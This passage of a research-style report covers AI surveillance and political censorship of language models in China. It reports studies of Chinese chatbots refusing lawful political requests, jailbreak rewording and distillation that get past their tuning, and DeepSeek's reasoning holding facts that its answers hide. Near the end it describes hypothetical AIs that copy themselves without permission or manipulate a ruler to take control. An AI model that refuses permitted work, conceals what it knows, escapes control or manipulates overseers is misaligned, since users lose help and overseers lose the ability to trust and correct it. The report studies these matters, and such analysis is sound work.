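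Some other change, such as rapid growth or a strict new party secretary, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which varies by chance. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it makes no difference when nobody wants to protest, so they combined local weather with data on whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China that day. They used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, then used only the unrest that these predictors explained.

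This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But it splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, which is probably the safer figure. The method would also fail if weather affected police purchases in some other way, for example by damaging harvests and local budgets, but holding local income and government revenue constant barely changed the result.

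The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying face recognition, they hired fewer officers and gave desk staff a larger share of the new posts. These changes suggest that the police bought the systems to use them rather than for show.

### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Police buy more face recognition where they expect trouble, so directly comparing places by how much they have would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much unrest rose in different places when the weather favoured it. Where police had an average stock of AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather increased unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. Face recognition and cameras together reduced the effect of the weather by about half, while cameras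 alone made no clear difference.

Unlike the weather, the amount of AI a place had bought was not random. Places that bought more may have been better governed, or more repressive in other ways. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply have more technology and less unrest. The estimate is also fairly uncertain. It narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance in the simplest version of the test, but meets it when the test holds all the local economic conditions constant.

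The study can't show how the systems discouraged protest. Police may have identified and arrested organisers, or people may have stayed home because they feared the cameras, but the grievances would remain in both cases.

### From police contracts to commercial products

A face-recognition system needs to learn from many images of the same people at different angles and in different light. Police have identity photographs and street video on a scale that few private companies can match. Data can also be reused. A company that trains a system on police video can apply what it has learned to a product for shops or banks, even if the police keep the video.

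Beraja and colleagues examined companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these companies had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers and three or four were for government. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford summary of an earlier version of the study, gives about four and three. The split is less reliable than the total because the software that sorted products by intended customer was right only 72% of the time.

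Contracts also bring money and political connections, which could explain the increase without any role for data. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. Police contracts led to 4 to 10 more products, depending on the method. The lowest estimate, which adjusts for the size of the company and the contract, was not statistically significant, so part of the advantage may come from size. However, companies with police contracts also produced more software for storing and managing large amounts of data, as one would expect if they had gained access to police records.

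After receiving police contracts, companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with other government contracts, which Beraja and colleagues describe as a tripling. Only about 1% of companies with such police contracts exported AI between 2014 and 2021. The estimate gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, which probably explains how the increase can be larger than that share.

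Beraja and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, that a ruler who keeps needing this technology can more credibly promise not to take its developers' property.

### How far the findings reach

Beraja and colleagues describe a mutually reinforcing relationship in which AI helps the regime control unrest and the regime's purchases help the AI industry. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI. They also acknowledge that most of the new software consisted of small product improvements. They would count a new version of a camera system for shops as an innovation, even though it isn't a scientific breakthrough.

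The political motive is an assumption too, since a police force might buy face recognition after a protest to catch thieves. Police contracts signed after quarters with little unrest increased commercial software by a similar or slightly smaller amount. Companies therefore seem to benefit from police contracts whatever the reason for them, and unrest matters mainly because it leads to more contracts.

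The largest gap in the evidence concerns the direction of research. When some face-recognition companies won contracts, competitors without contracts did not produce less software, so the contracts don't appear to have drawn resources away from rivals. But the study covers only face recognition, and its data would not show whether engineers who moved into that field would otherwise have worked on medical imaging or machine translation.

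The study also did not measure safety research. Police want a system that identifies the right person, which is a simple kind of controller-aligned AI. Paying for accuracy may improve such a system, but it does little to help anyone control an agent that resists being switched off. *Position* (2026), a paper on the political uses of alignment research, argues that methods for controlling language models can also serve a censor.

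It is unclear whether the commercial benefits extend to language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models learn mainly from published text and computer code, which police do not own. Police files might help a company build a better tool for detectives, but they would probably do little to improve its general-purpose model.

### Language models in policing and censorship

Chinese authorities have nevertheless adopted language models quickly. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that many local police forces announced in 2025 that they were using DeepSeek's models. Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu province, said their system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family background and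 risk assessments.

Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023. Their system recommends charges and sentences. A human still decides, but disagreeing with the system takes more work than agreeing with it. If it recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain why and complete an approval form for a superior.

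China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes patents for systems that go further and try to predict unrest from cameras, sound sensors, social media and reports by neighbourhood workers. A university in Chongqing designed one for petitioners, people who ask the authorities to correct an injustice. It would rate them as high risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had been without steady work for over a year, or had stayed indoors for at least a week. China Media Project notes that many of these systems may never be fully deployed.

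Censorship has created a larger commercial market. Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, so even small companies need a way to remove forbidden material. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have developed AI that does this and sell it to others. Ryan and colleagues also looked at 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found that companies still wanted people to judge satire, coded language and changes in the party line. The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Many of these censors also report the software's mistakes to engineers, which provides data for improving it.

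Minority languages provide the clearest evidence that the state is steering research. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few to attract much commercial investment in language models. In 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory that develops models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. One of its main research areas is analysing public opinion. Ryan and colleagues found that an explicit purpose of the state's work on minority languages was to monitor and control communication, though the same models could also translate medical advice or help children to learn.

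A new Chinese law may add to the demand for surveillance. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, note that it bars parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. They argue that only AI could provide enough labour to enforce such a broad law.

Police demand can also reward products that do not work. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a Beijing trade fair in June advertised cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and core motivation. A camera can plausibly estimate a pulse from small changes in skin colour, but whether it can read a motive from a face is much more doubtful. A suspect in a Chinese police station has little opportunity to challenge the result.

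The systems may also be less connected than they appear. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 procurement notices and concluded that the systems were partly coordinated at best and that their effectiveness was uncertain. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei and Rinaldi, 2026), a RAND report, describes AI as a way to work around that fragmented bureaucracy without reorganising it, and warns that this may create new vulnerabilities.

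### Surveillance AI abroad

Exports let companies keep growing when demand from Chinese police slows. Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, but its total export sales are hard to establish. Beraja and colleagues searched news reports, company announcements and a bibliography on AI surveillance, and found 176 export deals by the face-recognition companies in their study, but secret deals would not appear in these sources.

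Some of the larger claims about surveillance AI also count other equipment. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) reports from a Chinese police-technology fair that displayed a robot dog able to fire a net at a person with a knife. The industry exports to more than 20 countries, but those exports include devices for restraining suspects, so the figure is weak evidence of how far surveillance AI has spread.

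China also wants to use some of its tools on people abroad. Ryan and colleagues found plans to monitor opinion among speakers of Uyghur and other minority languages in countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese government may therefore monitor exiles even if the country where they live has bought none of these tools.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

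A ruler gains from surveillance only if it finds the right people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that systems for predicting threats face a problem that better technology cannot remove. Such a system gives each person a score, and officials must choose how high a score triggers an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people.

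Genuine threats are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. It will probably find all ten threats, but it will wrongly flag about 10,000 other people, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. At the same rates, a system that scanned all 1.4 billion people in China would produce about 14 million false alarms.

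The first row of the table below shows this example. The other rows use invented figures to show what happens when officials raise the threshold or buy a much better system.

| System | Alarm threshold | Real threats found, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate | Low | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| The same system | Higher | 8 | 1,000 |
| The same system | Very high | 5 | 100 |
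| A much better system | Low | 9.9 | 100 |

The best threshold for the ruler depends on what each mistake costs him. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, M is his loss from missing a threat and F is his loss from punishing an innocent person, he gains by acting on the alarm when

pM > (1 − p)F.

If only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, a ruler will act on all of them when missing a threat harms him more than about 1,000 times as much as punishing an innocent person. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect false alarms to hurt the ruler because they waste police time and anger people who had been loyal. That is plausible for a system that covers the whole population, but less so when the people falsely flagged belong to a minority that the ruler does not depend on.

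In Xinjiang, for example, where most Uyghurs live, early versions of the police platform IJOP wrongly classified some people as high risk. According to Ryan and colleagues, police had orders to follow the platform without question. The authorities evidently preferred detaining innocent people to missing a suspect.

Democracies can misuse such systems too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares IJOP with five systems from Russia, Israel, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. It finds that features such as weak human oversight and the use of administrative data for policing appear under both kinds of government.

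### Health codes and hijab cameras

Anastasopoulos and Lian use China's Covid health codes to show how a threshold can cause political trouble. The codes reduced each person's infection risk to green, yellow or red, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling or leaving home. Some people went into quarantine because of a false red code, with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite the use of red codes against the bank depositors in Zhengzhou.

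Public anger at the Covid controls grew during 2022. In October, a protester hung banners attacking the country's "dictator" on a Beijing bridge. In November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against lockdowns and censorship. The government lifted most of its Covid restrictions on 7 December, but also detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern, in which the authorities tighten control until it provokes a reaction and then suddenly loosen it, "threshold whiplash".

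The case gives the argument only limited support. People protested mainly against lockdowns, which would have caused anger even if every code had been correct. The economic cost of the restrictions also pushed the government to change course. The red codes in Zhengzhou were deliberate, so a more accurate system would not have prevented them.

After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's authorities installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory hijab rules. Many women continued to go out without a headscarf. In January 2026, millions joined protests in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

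The cameras failed because so many people disobeyed openly that identifying them was no longer enough to deter them. Again, false alarms were not the cause, since cameras can show whether a woman is wearing a headscarf without predicting anything. Surveillance can help a regime pick out a few organisers, but it is much less useful once the police know that most of a city is against them.

### Whether better AI would solve the problem

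Anastasopoulos and Lian distinguish between identifying a known person and predicting which unknown person will become a threat. They accept that AI is good at identifying known people. In 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had staged a solo protest. This distinction helps reconcile their argument with the findings of Beraja and colleagues. Police can use face recognition to find people who have already attended a protest, and the fear of being found may keep others away, even if no system can predict who will protest next.

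The claim that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic is too strong, because the number of false alarms depends directly on the error rate. In a scan of a million people, a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 100 would produce ten false alarms instead of 10,000. A police force could easily investigate the 20 people flagged.

Language models could also reduce the time officers spend on false alarms. If an officer needs an hour to check each alarm, 10,000 alarms will take about five years of full-time work. A model could read the same files in a day. If this second check also wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people, and its errors were independent of the first system's, only about 100 false alarms would remain. In practice, the two systems would probably make many of the same mistakes, because both would flag people for the same unusual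 habits.

Other obstacles are harder to overcome with better models. Once people know which words or movements attract attention, they avoid them. Officials may hide unrest or exaggerate threats to please their superiors, which corrupts the data. Some information also does not exist in advance. For example, a person who joins a protest on impulse has no earlier plan for a system to discover.

Arresting people before they act makes it difficult to learn from the mistakes of the system that flagged them. If the police detain everyone it flags and no protest follows, the arrests may have prevented one, or there may never have been any risk of one. The police cannot tell which, and the company that sold them the system has little reason to find out.

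## How political loyalty is written into AI models

Police contracts give Chinese companies a reason to develop surveillance products. The government shapes chatbots and other generative AI, which produces text, images or video, mainly through regulation. To offer such a service to the public, a company must show that the service's output stays within political limits. This requirement affects the text the company trains the model on, the behaviour it rewards and the answers it lets users see.

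Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, explains the government's concern in an essay translated by Cowhig (2026). In Cowhig's summary, AI could mass-produce convincing, human-sounding text and so threaten political security, the official term for the safety of Communist Party rule and the political system.

### What a developer must do before release

The registration system began with recommendation algorithms, which decide what posts and videos people see. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has since March 2022 required major platforms to file details of any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The platforms must also assess the algorithm's risks themselves and update the filing when the algorithm changes.

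In 2023 the government issued similar rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures. Pan and Xu describe the main provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom, as the party defines them. It also prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before release. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Slovak think tank CEIAS.

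A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out how to carry out the assessment. It took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks, from subversion to copyright infringement.

| What the developer tests | Size of the test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random samples before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
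| Training data after filtering | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

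The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it every week. It must check what users type and suspend service for those who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

These requirements affect every stage of a language model's development. The developer must filter the huge collection of text used in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word. The developer then tunes the model with sample answers and with scores for the model's own answers. Once the service is running, separate software can block questions or answers that the tuned model would have allowed.

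A model that refused every political question would fail, because the questions it must answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes. The developer therefore has to teach it to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way. However, developers draw up their own question banks, and CEIAS points out that they probably write the harmless questions too, so a model could pass while refusing many other harmless questions on nearby subjects.

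Companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax also helped to draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but CEIAS reports that providers must pass its tests to get approval. The CAC also enforces the rules after models are released. Pan and Xu cite the CAC's account of a campaign between April and July 2025, in which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their filters for political and pornographic content.

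### Political content and physical danger

The standard divides its 31 risks into five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences and seven are violations of other people's rights. The remaining two concern inaccurate or useless answers in services such as medicine and finance. The first group covers subversion, separatism and damage to the national image, but also terrorism, violence and pornography, which most governments restrict in some way.

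Political risks get more attention than physical ones. A developer's main question bank must contain at least 50 questions about inciting subversion, but only 20 about endangering someone's physical or mental health. The questions a model must refuse are only required to cover core socialist values and discrimination. The list of risks has no separate entry for help with biological weapons or hacking, though a developer could test for some of this under terrorism or a general entry for illegal content. Other official documents address loss of control.

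The standard does include technical security. Developers must look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger, and for weaknesses in their software. They must also monitor attempts to manipulate the model and keep training computers separate from those that serve the public. Services for critical infrastructure or automatic control need protection appropriate to the risk, but the standard sets no pass rate for this protection.

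Tests by the US agency CAISI suggest that some Chinese developers are less strict about physical and technical dangers than about politics. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, has safeguards that block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of comparable US models and allow it to help develop cyberattacks. In a 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets round safeguards), compared with 8% for the US models.

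This fits a government that cares most about staying in power, but there are other explanations. A standard for public chatbots will naturally focus on what they tell people, and companies with less money and computing power may spend less on safeguards.

### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five US models, some from 2023 and some from 2025. They based the questions on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

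When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The US models refused between 0% and 3% of the time. The two groups differed less in their rates of completely inaccurate answers, which were 8% to 22% for the Chinese models and 6% to 10% for the US models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology. Such an answer misleads the user more than a refusal would, but it may not be deliberate, because weak models also invent facts when nobody has tuned them to hide anything.

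High refusal rates might just mean that a model is generally cautious. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* with ten newer models, including DeepSeek, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The refusal rates for requests in English were as follows:

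| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four US models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to give it for Chinese cities. General caution cannot explain this difference. The US models were also more cautious about China, perhaps because organising a petition there can be dangerous for the user.

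Liu and colleagues also varied whether the user wanted to express an opinion or to organise other people. For causes critical of the government, the Chinese models refused 42% of requests to express an opinion and 66% of requests to organise. For causes that supported the government, they refused 24% and 54%. This fits selectorate theory's prediction that a threatened ruler will restrict whatever helps people organise. The restriction seems to affect even the ruler's supporters.

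However, a 42% refusal rate for simple criticism is higher than that theory would suggest. Research on Chinese social media has found that censors often left criticism online while removing posts that could help people organise. Liu and colleagues argue that criticism tells rulers about grievances and corrupt officials, so a model that refuses it deprives them of useful information. A developer has different incentives, because it risks punishment for a forbidden answer but loses little by refusing too much. Most of the Chinese models can distinguish criticism from organisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly classified 95% of the criticism as not involving organisation.

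Broader comparisons between countries are less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between Chinese and US models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But about a quarter of the possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups gave a difference at least as large, and the 18-point difference disappeared without the two most permissive US models.

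### Answers in other languages and about other countries

CAISI measures how often a model agrees with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In September 2025 it reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as four US models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1's rate on one set of questions was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese. In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

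CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, and its report on DeepSeek came with a statement from the commerce secretary that US AI dominates. However, academic studies have produced similar findings, which makes CAISI's more credible. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that CAISI had stopped releasing censorship results for Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

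Counting only refusals can make comparisons between languages misleading. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about foreign countries shrank by 42 percentage points. But evasive answers, such as advice to use official channels, rose from 2% of responses in English to 23% in Chinese. Refusals can also have nonpolitical causes. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that some models refused because they lacked information about the person. Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, but so did the French model Mistral.

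The CEIAS study asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about Taiwan and each of 36 countries, on subjects ranging from food to human rights. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to praising the Communist Party's foreign policy. On sensitive subjects, Kimi did this in about a third of its English answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, whether or not the country was friendly to China. On the ten most sensitive subjects, the average share of such answers across all four models rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin.

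The exact percentages are uncertain because CEIAS used Claude, a US model, to score the answers and asked each question only once in each language. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, which sends requests to various companies that run them, and some of these companies may have added their own instructions. Still, the models differed a great deal under the same conditions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 inserted party content in about 14% of answers on the ten most sensitive subjects in both languages, so Chinese rules do not force every company to build a model that changes the subject as often as some of the others do. On Taiwan, though, all four models had high failure rates, even on trivial questions.

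### Training data or deliberate tuning

A Chinese model might avoid a subject because its developer tuned it to, or because censors had already removed most of the relevant text from the Chinese internet. Pan and Xu tried to separate these explanations by asking models the same questions in English and Chinese. If missing Chinese text were the main cause, each model should refuse much less often in English. The models did refuse less often in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and US models.

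The Chinese models refused far less often on a set of 30 less sensitive questions than on the full set. This counts against the idea that they refused simply because they were worse models or served a different market. Censored training data could still be a cause, because censorship removes text on sensitive subjects in particular. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least often, but its academic origins could explain that.

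Refusals look more like the result of tuning than of missing data. A model with no data on a subject will often make something up, whereas these models apologise or recommend official sources. Stronger evidence comes from a study by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, summarised by CEIAS, of the reasoning that DeepSeek writes out before it answers. This reasoning contained sensitive facts that were changed or left out in the final answer, so the model had evidently learned them. In another study that CEIAS summarises, researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own computers and still found censorship, so at least some of it is in the model's parameters rather than the company's website.

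Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove regulation caused the censorship, and Liu and colleagues cannot separate the effects of data, tuning and company policy. The most plausible explanation is that tuning causes most of the refusals and that censored data also contributes to omissions and favourable descriptions.

### State media in models built elsewhere

Censored and official text also reaches developers outside China, who collect much of their training data from the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identified 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text, with long passages that matched news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The matches made up only 1.6% of all the Chinese documents,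 but 3% to 24% of those mentioning particular political leaders and institutions. Just 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by further training Meta's Llama 2 on different kinds of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

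This experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but commercial developers train on far more varied data. Waight and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each was originally in. The judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by chance.

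Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. They found that the less free a country's press was, the more favourably commercial models tended to describe its government in the local language. This is only a correlation, though they got the same results when they repeated the test on newer models. The comparison leaves out Russia and the Gulf monarchies, whose languages are widely spoken elsewhere.

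State media may influence models more in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles, found that state media accounts for up to 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. A Uyghur speaker who avoids Chinese chatbots may therefore still use a model that learned the language partly from state media.

Russia influences training data too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that Russia's English-language state media covers international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrates on Ukraine. This gives Russia more opportunity to influence what a model learns about other countries. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, remove some Russian text to limit this influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian web pages on certain subjects mostly present the official view because the law suppresses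 the alternatives. The filter is also a political decision, but the developers describe it openly, so others can criticise it.

### Whether political tuning is a kind of alignment work

Some researchers argue that political tuning uses the same methods as alignment, with a different target. The Chinese standard supports this view. It recommends that developers collect examples of safe answers, tune the model on them and test it again. A US company might use a similar procedure to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. The standard also applies the same pass rate to subversion, discrimination and invasion of privacy, so the same engineers could work on all three. A model that reliably hides what the regulator wants hidden is controller-aligned in that respect, even though it does not serve its users.

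Some controls, however, limit what users see without changing how the model would respond. Keyword filters work on any model, and Ernie Bot's website sometimes ends a conversation and deletes it.

The tuning can also be easy to get round. Liu and colleagues used software to reword English requests that the Chinese models had refused, and the models then helped in about 75% of cases. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a new model that researchers distilled from one of DeepSeek's, meaning they trained it on the DeepSeek model's output. DeepSeek's model had claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new one acknowledged them. These weaknesses are not specific to political tuning, since the same DeepSeek models are also easy to talk into helping with malicious requests. Claude and Gemini resisted rewording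 much better, so the same methods can produce more robust refusals.

The answer about Australia is a more revealing failure. A regulator presumably wants a model to defend the party when someone asks about China, but has little reason to want one that cannot describe Australian foreign policy. The model seems to have learned a broader rule than anyone intended, a common problem in alignment.

Developers use largely the same methods to make a model politically loyal and to keep it under human control, but expertise in one may not carry over to the other. The Chinese political tests check a model's answers to single questions. A company could become very good at passing them and still learn little about whether an agent will keep to its instructions during a long task, accept correction and behave the same way when nobody is watching, which it would need to know to prevent a loss of control.

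### Whether teaching a model to hide facts makes it less reliable

Training a model to conceal facts about Tiananmen might also make it less honest about other subjects. In a similar case, Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user also made it deceptive and hostile in unrelated conversations. However, a model trained to conceal political facts might learn to do so only on a few subjects.

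The security company CrowdStrike, whose work CEIAS summarises, found that DeepSeek-R1 normally produced insecure code about 19% of the time. When the request mentioned a politically sensitive detail, such as that the code would be used in Tibet, severe weaknesses became up to 50% more likely, even though the programming task had nothing to do with politics. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao.

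DeepSeek's reasoning contained facts that its answers hid from the user. Developers can watch for bad behaviour by reading what a model writes while it works on a task, but this becomes less useful if tuning teaches the model to reason one way and answer another. In this case, someone reading the reasoning would still have found the hidden facts.

Other evidence suggests that the damage is limited. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on a set of mathematics problems (93%) and almost the same on a broad test of knowledge (89%). The models in the CEIAS study gave clear answers about food, geography and education in other countries. The gap between Chinese and US models was much smaller on Pan and Xu's less sensitive questions. The CrowdStrike result appeared only when the request included a political reference. DeepSeek also often wrote insecure code in response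 to ordinary requests, but that could simply mean that the company had put less effort into security.

None of these studies compares two copies of the same model that differ only in political tuning. Testing both copies for honesty on unrelated subjects would give far better evidence than comparing models from different companies. Researchers have begun to use Chinese models in related work. *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms* recommends them for testing methods of extracting information that a model is hiding, because they refuse to discuss, downplay and lie about certain subjects without any special preparation.

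The evidence so far supports only the claim that political tuning makes a model less reliable on forbidden subjects, on related ones, and sometimes on ordinary tasks that mention them. This could also harm the Chinese government. For example, an official who used a public version of Kimi to find out how another country treats its opposition might be given the party's own slogans.

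## Whether fear of losing control makes rulers cautious about AI

Chinese regulators check whether a chatbot will repeat forbidden ideas. But a far more capable AI could endanger the Communist Party without saying anything forbidden, if it gained control of networks or weapons and nobody could stop it. Some people expect authoritarian rulers to be unusually careful with such AI because they are unusually unwilling to share power. Others expect them to take more risks than elected leaders because they have more to lose by falling behind a rival.

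### Why a ruler might fear disobedient AI

Authoritarian leaders usually lose power to people close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders overthrew about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. Rulers who last have therefore learned to watch anyone who controls troops, money or information. An AI that ran a state's payments, communications and drones would control more of these than any general does, and nobody could determine its aims by inspecting its parameters.

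Suppose a new model plans troop movements better than the general staff, but in one of 50 trials it copied itself to another server without permission. A ruler who would dismiss a general for moving one regiment without orders has much the same reason to reject the model.

He could also act quickly. In May 2021 the Chinese authorities announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of computers. No legislature debated the decision and no court delayed it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from 44% in May to zero in July. By September it was above 20% again, apparently because miners had kept working in secret. A data centre that can train a frontier model would be harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine.

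### Harari's argument about manipulating one person

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari gives dictators a more specific reason to worry. An AI that tried to take power in the United States would have to get past Congress, the courts, state governors, the press and large companies, but in a dictatorship it would only have to manipulate one powerful and suspicious person. Harari's example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri. Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled what information reached him and used that position to destroy rivals.

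Harari imagines a security algorithm that wakes a leader at four in the morning, reports that the defence minister is planning a coup, and asks for permission to kill the minister. If the leader always agrees, the algorithm can remove anyone by inventing a plot, but if he refuses, a real plotter may kill him. He has no easy way to check the report because his evidence comes from the same system, so the suspicion that protected him from human rivals now makes him easier to manipulate.

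Although this argument shows that dictatorships are vulnerable, dictators may still not be careful. A ruler who understood the danger could keep separate sources of information and refuse to let any AI recommend arrests, but one who did not would put himself and his country in more danger than an elected leader would. The argument also applies less to a party whose senior leaders can check information with one another, though Xi's concentration of power has weakened that protection in China.

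An AI may not need to deceive anyone to gain control. Harari put more weight on people handing it important decisions for the sake of efficiency, competition and convenience than on deception, in an interview with *The Economist* that 数智奔流 (2026) published in Chinese in *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧*. He said this was not inevitable and that humans were still in control in 2026. Authoritarian officials face the same temptation. The Xinjiang police, for example, followed their platform's recommendations without question.

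### Why rewards and punishments may not work

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI is neither motivated by sanctions nor susceptible to them. A general, by contrast, obeys partly because he wants to keep his house and stay out of prison. Law depends on someone who can understand a rule and answer for breaking it, and an AI agent has no legal personality. Veitch concludes that authoritarian states are as exposed to this problem as democracies are, just as even the most autocratic government cannot stop the wind from carrying pollution over its borders.

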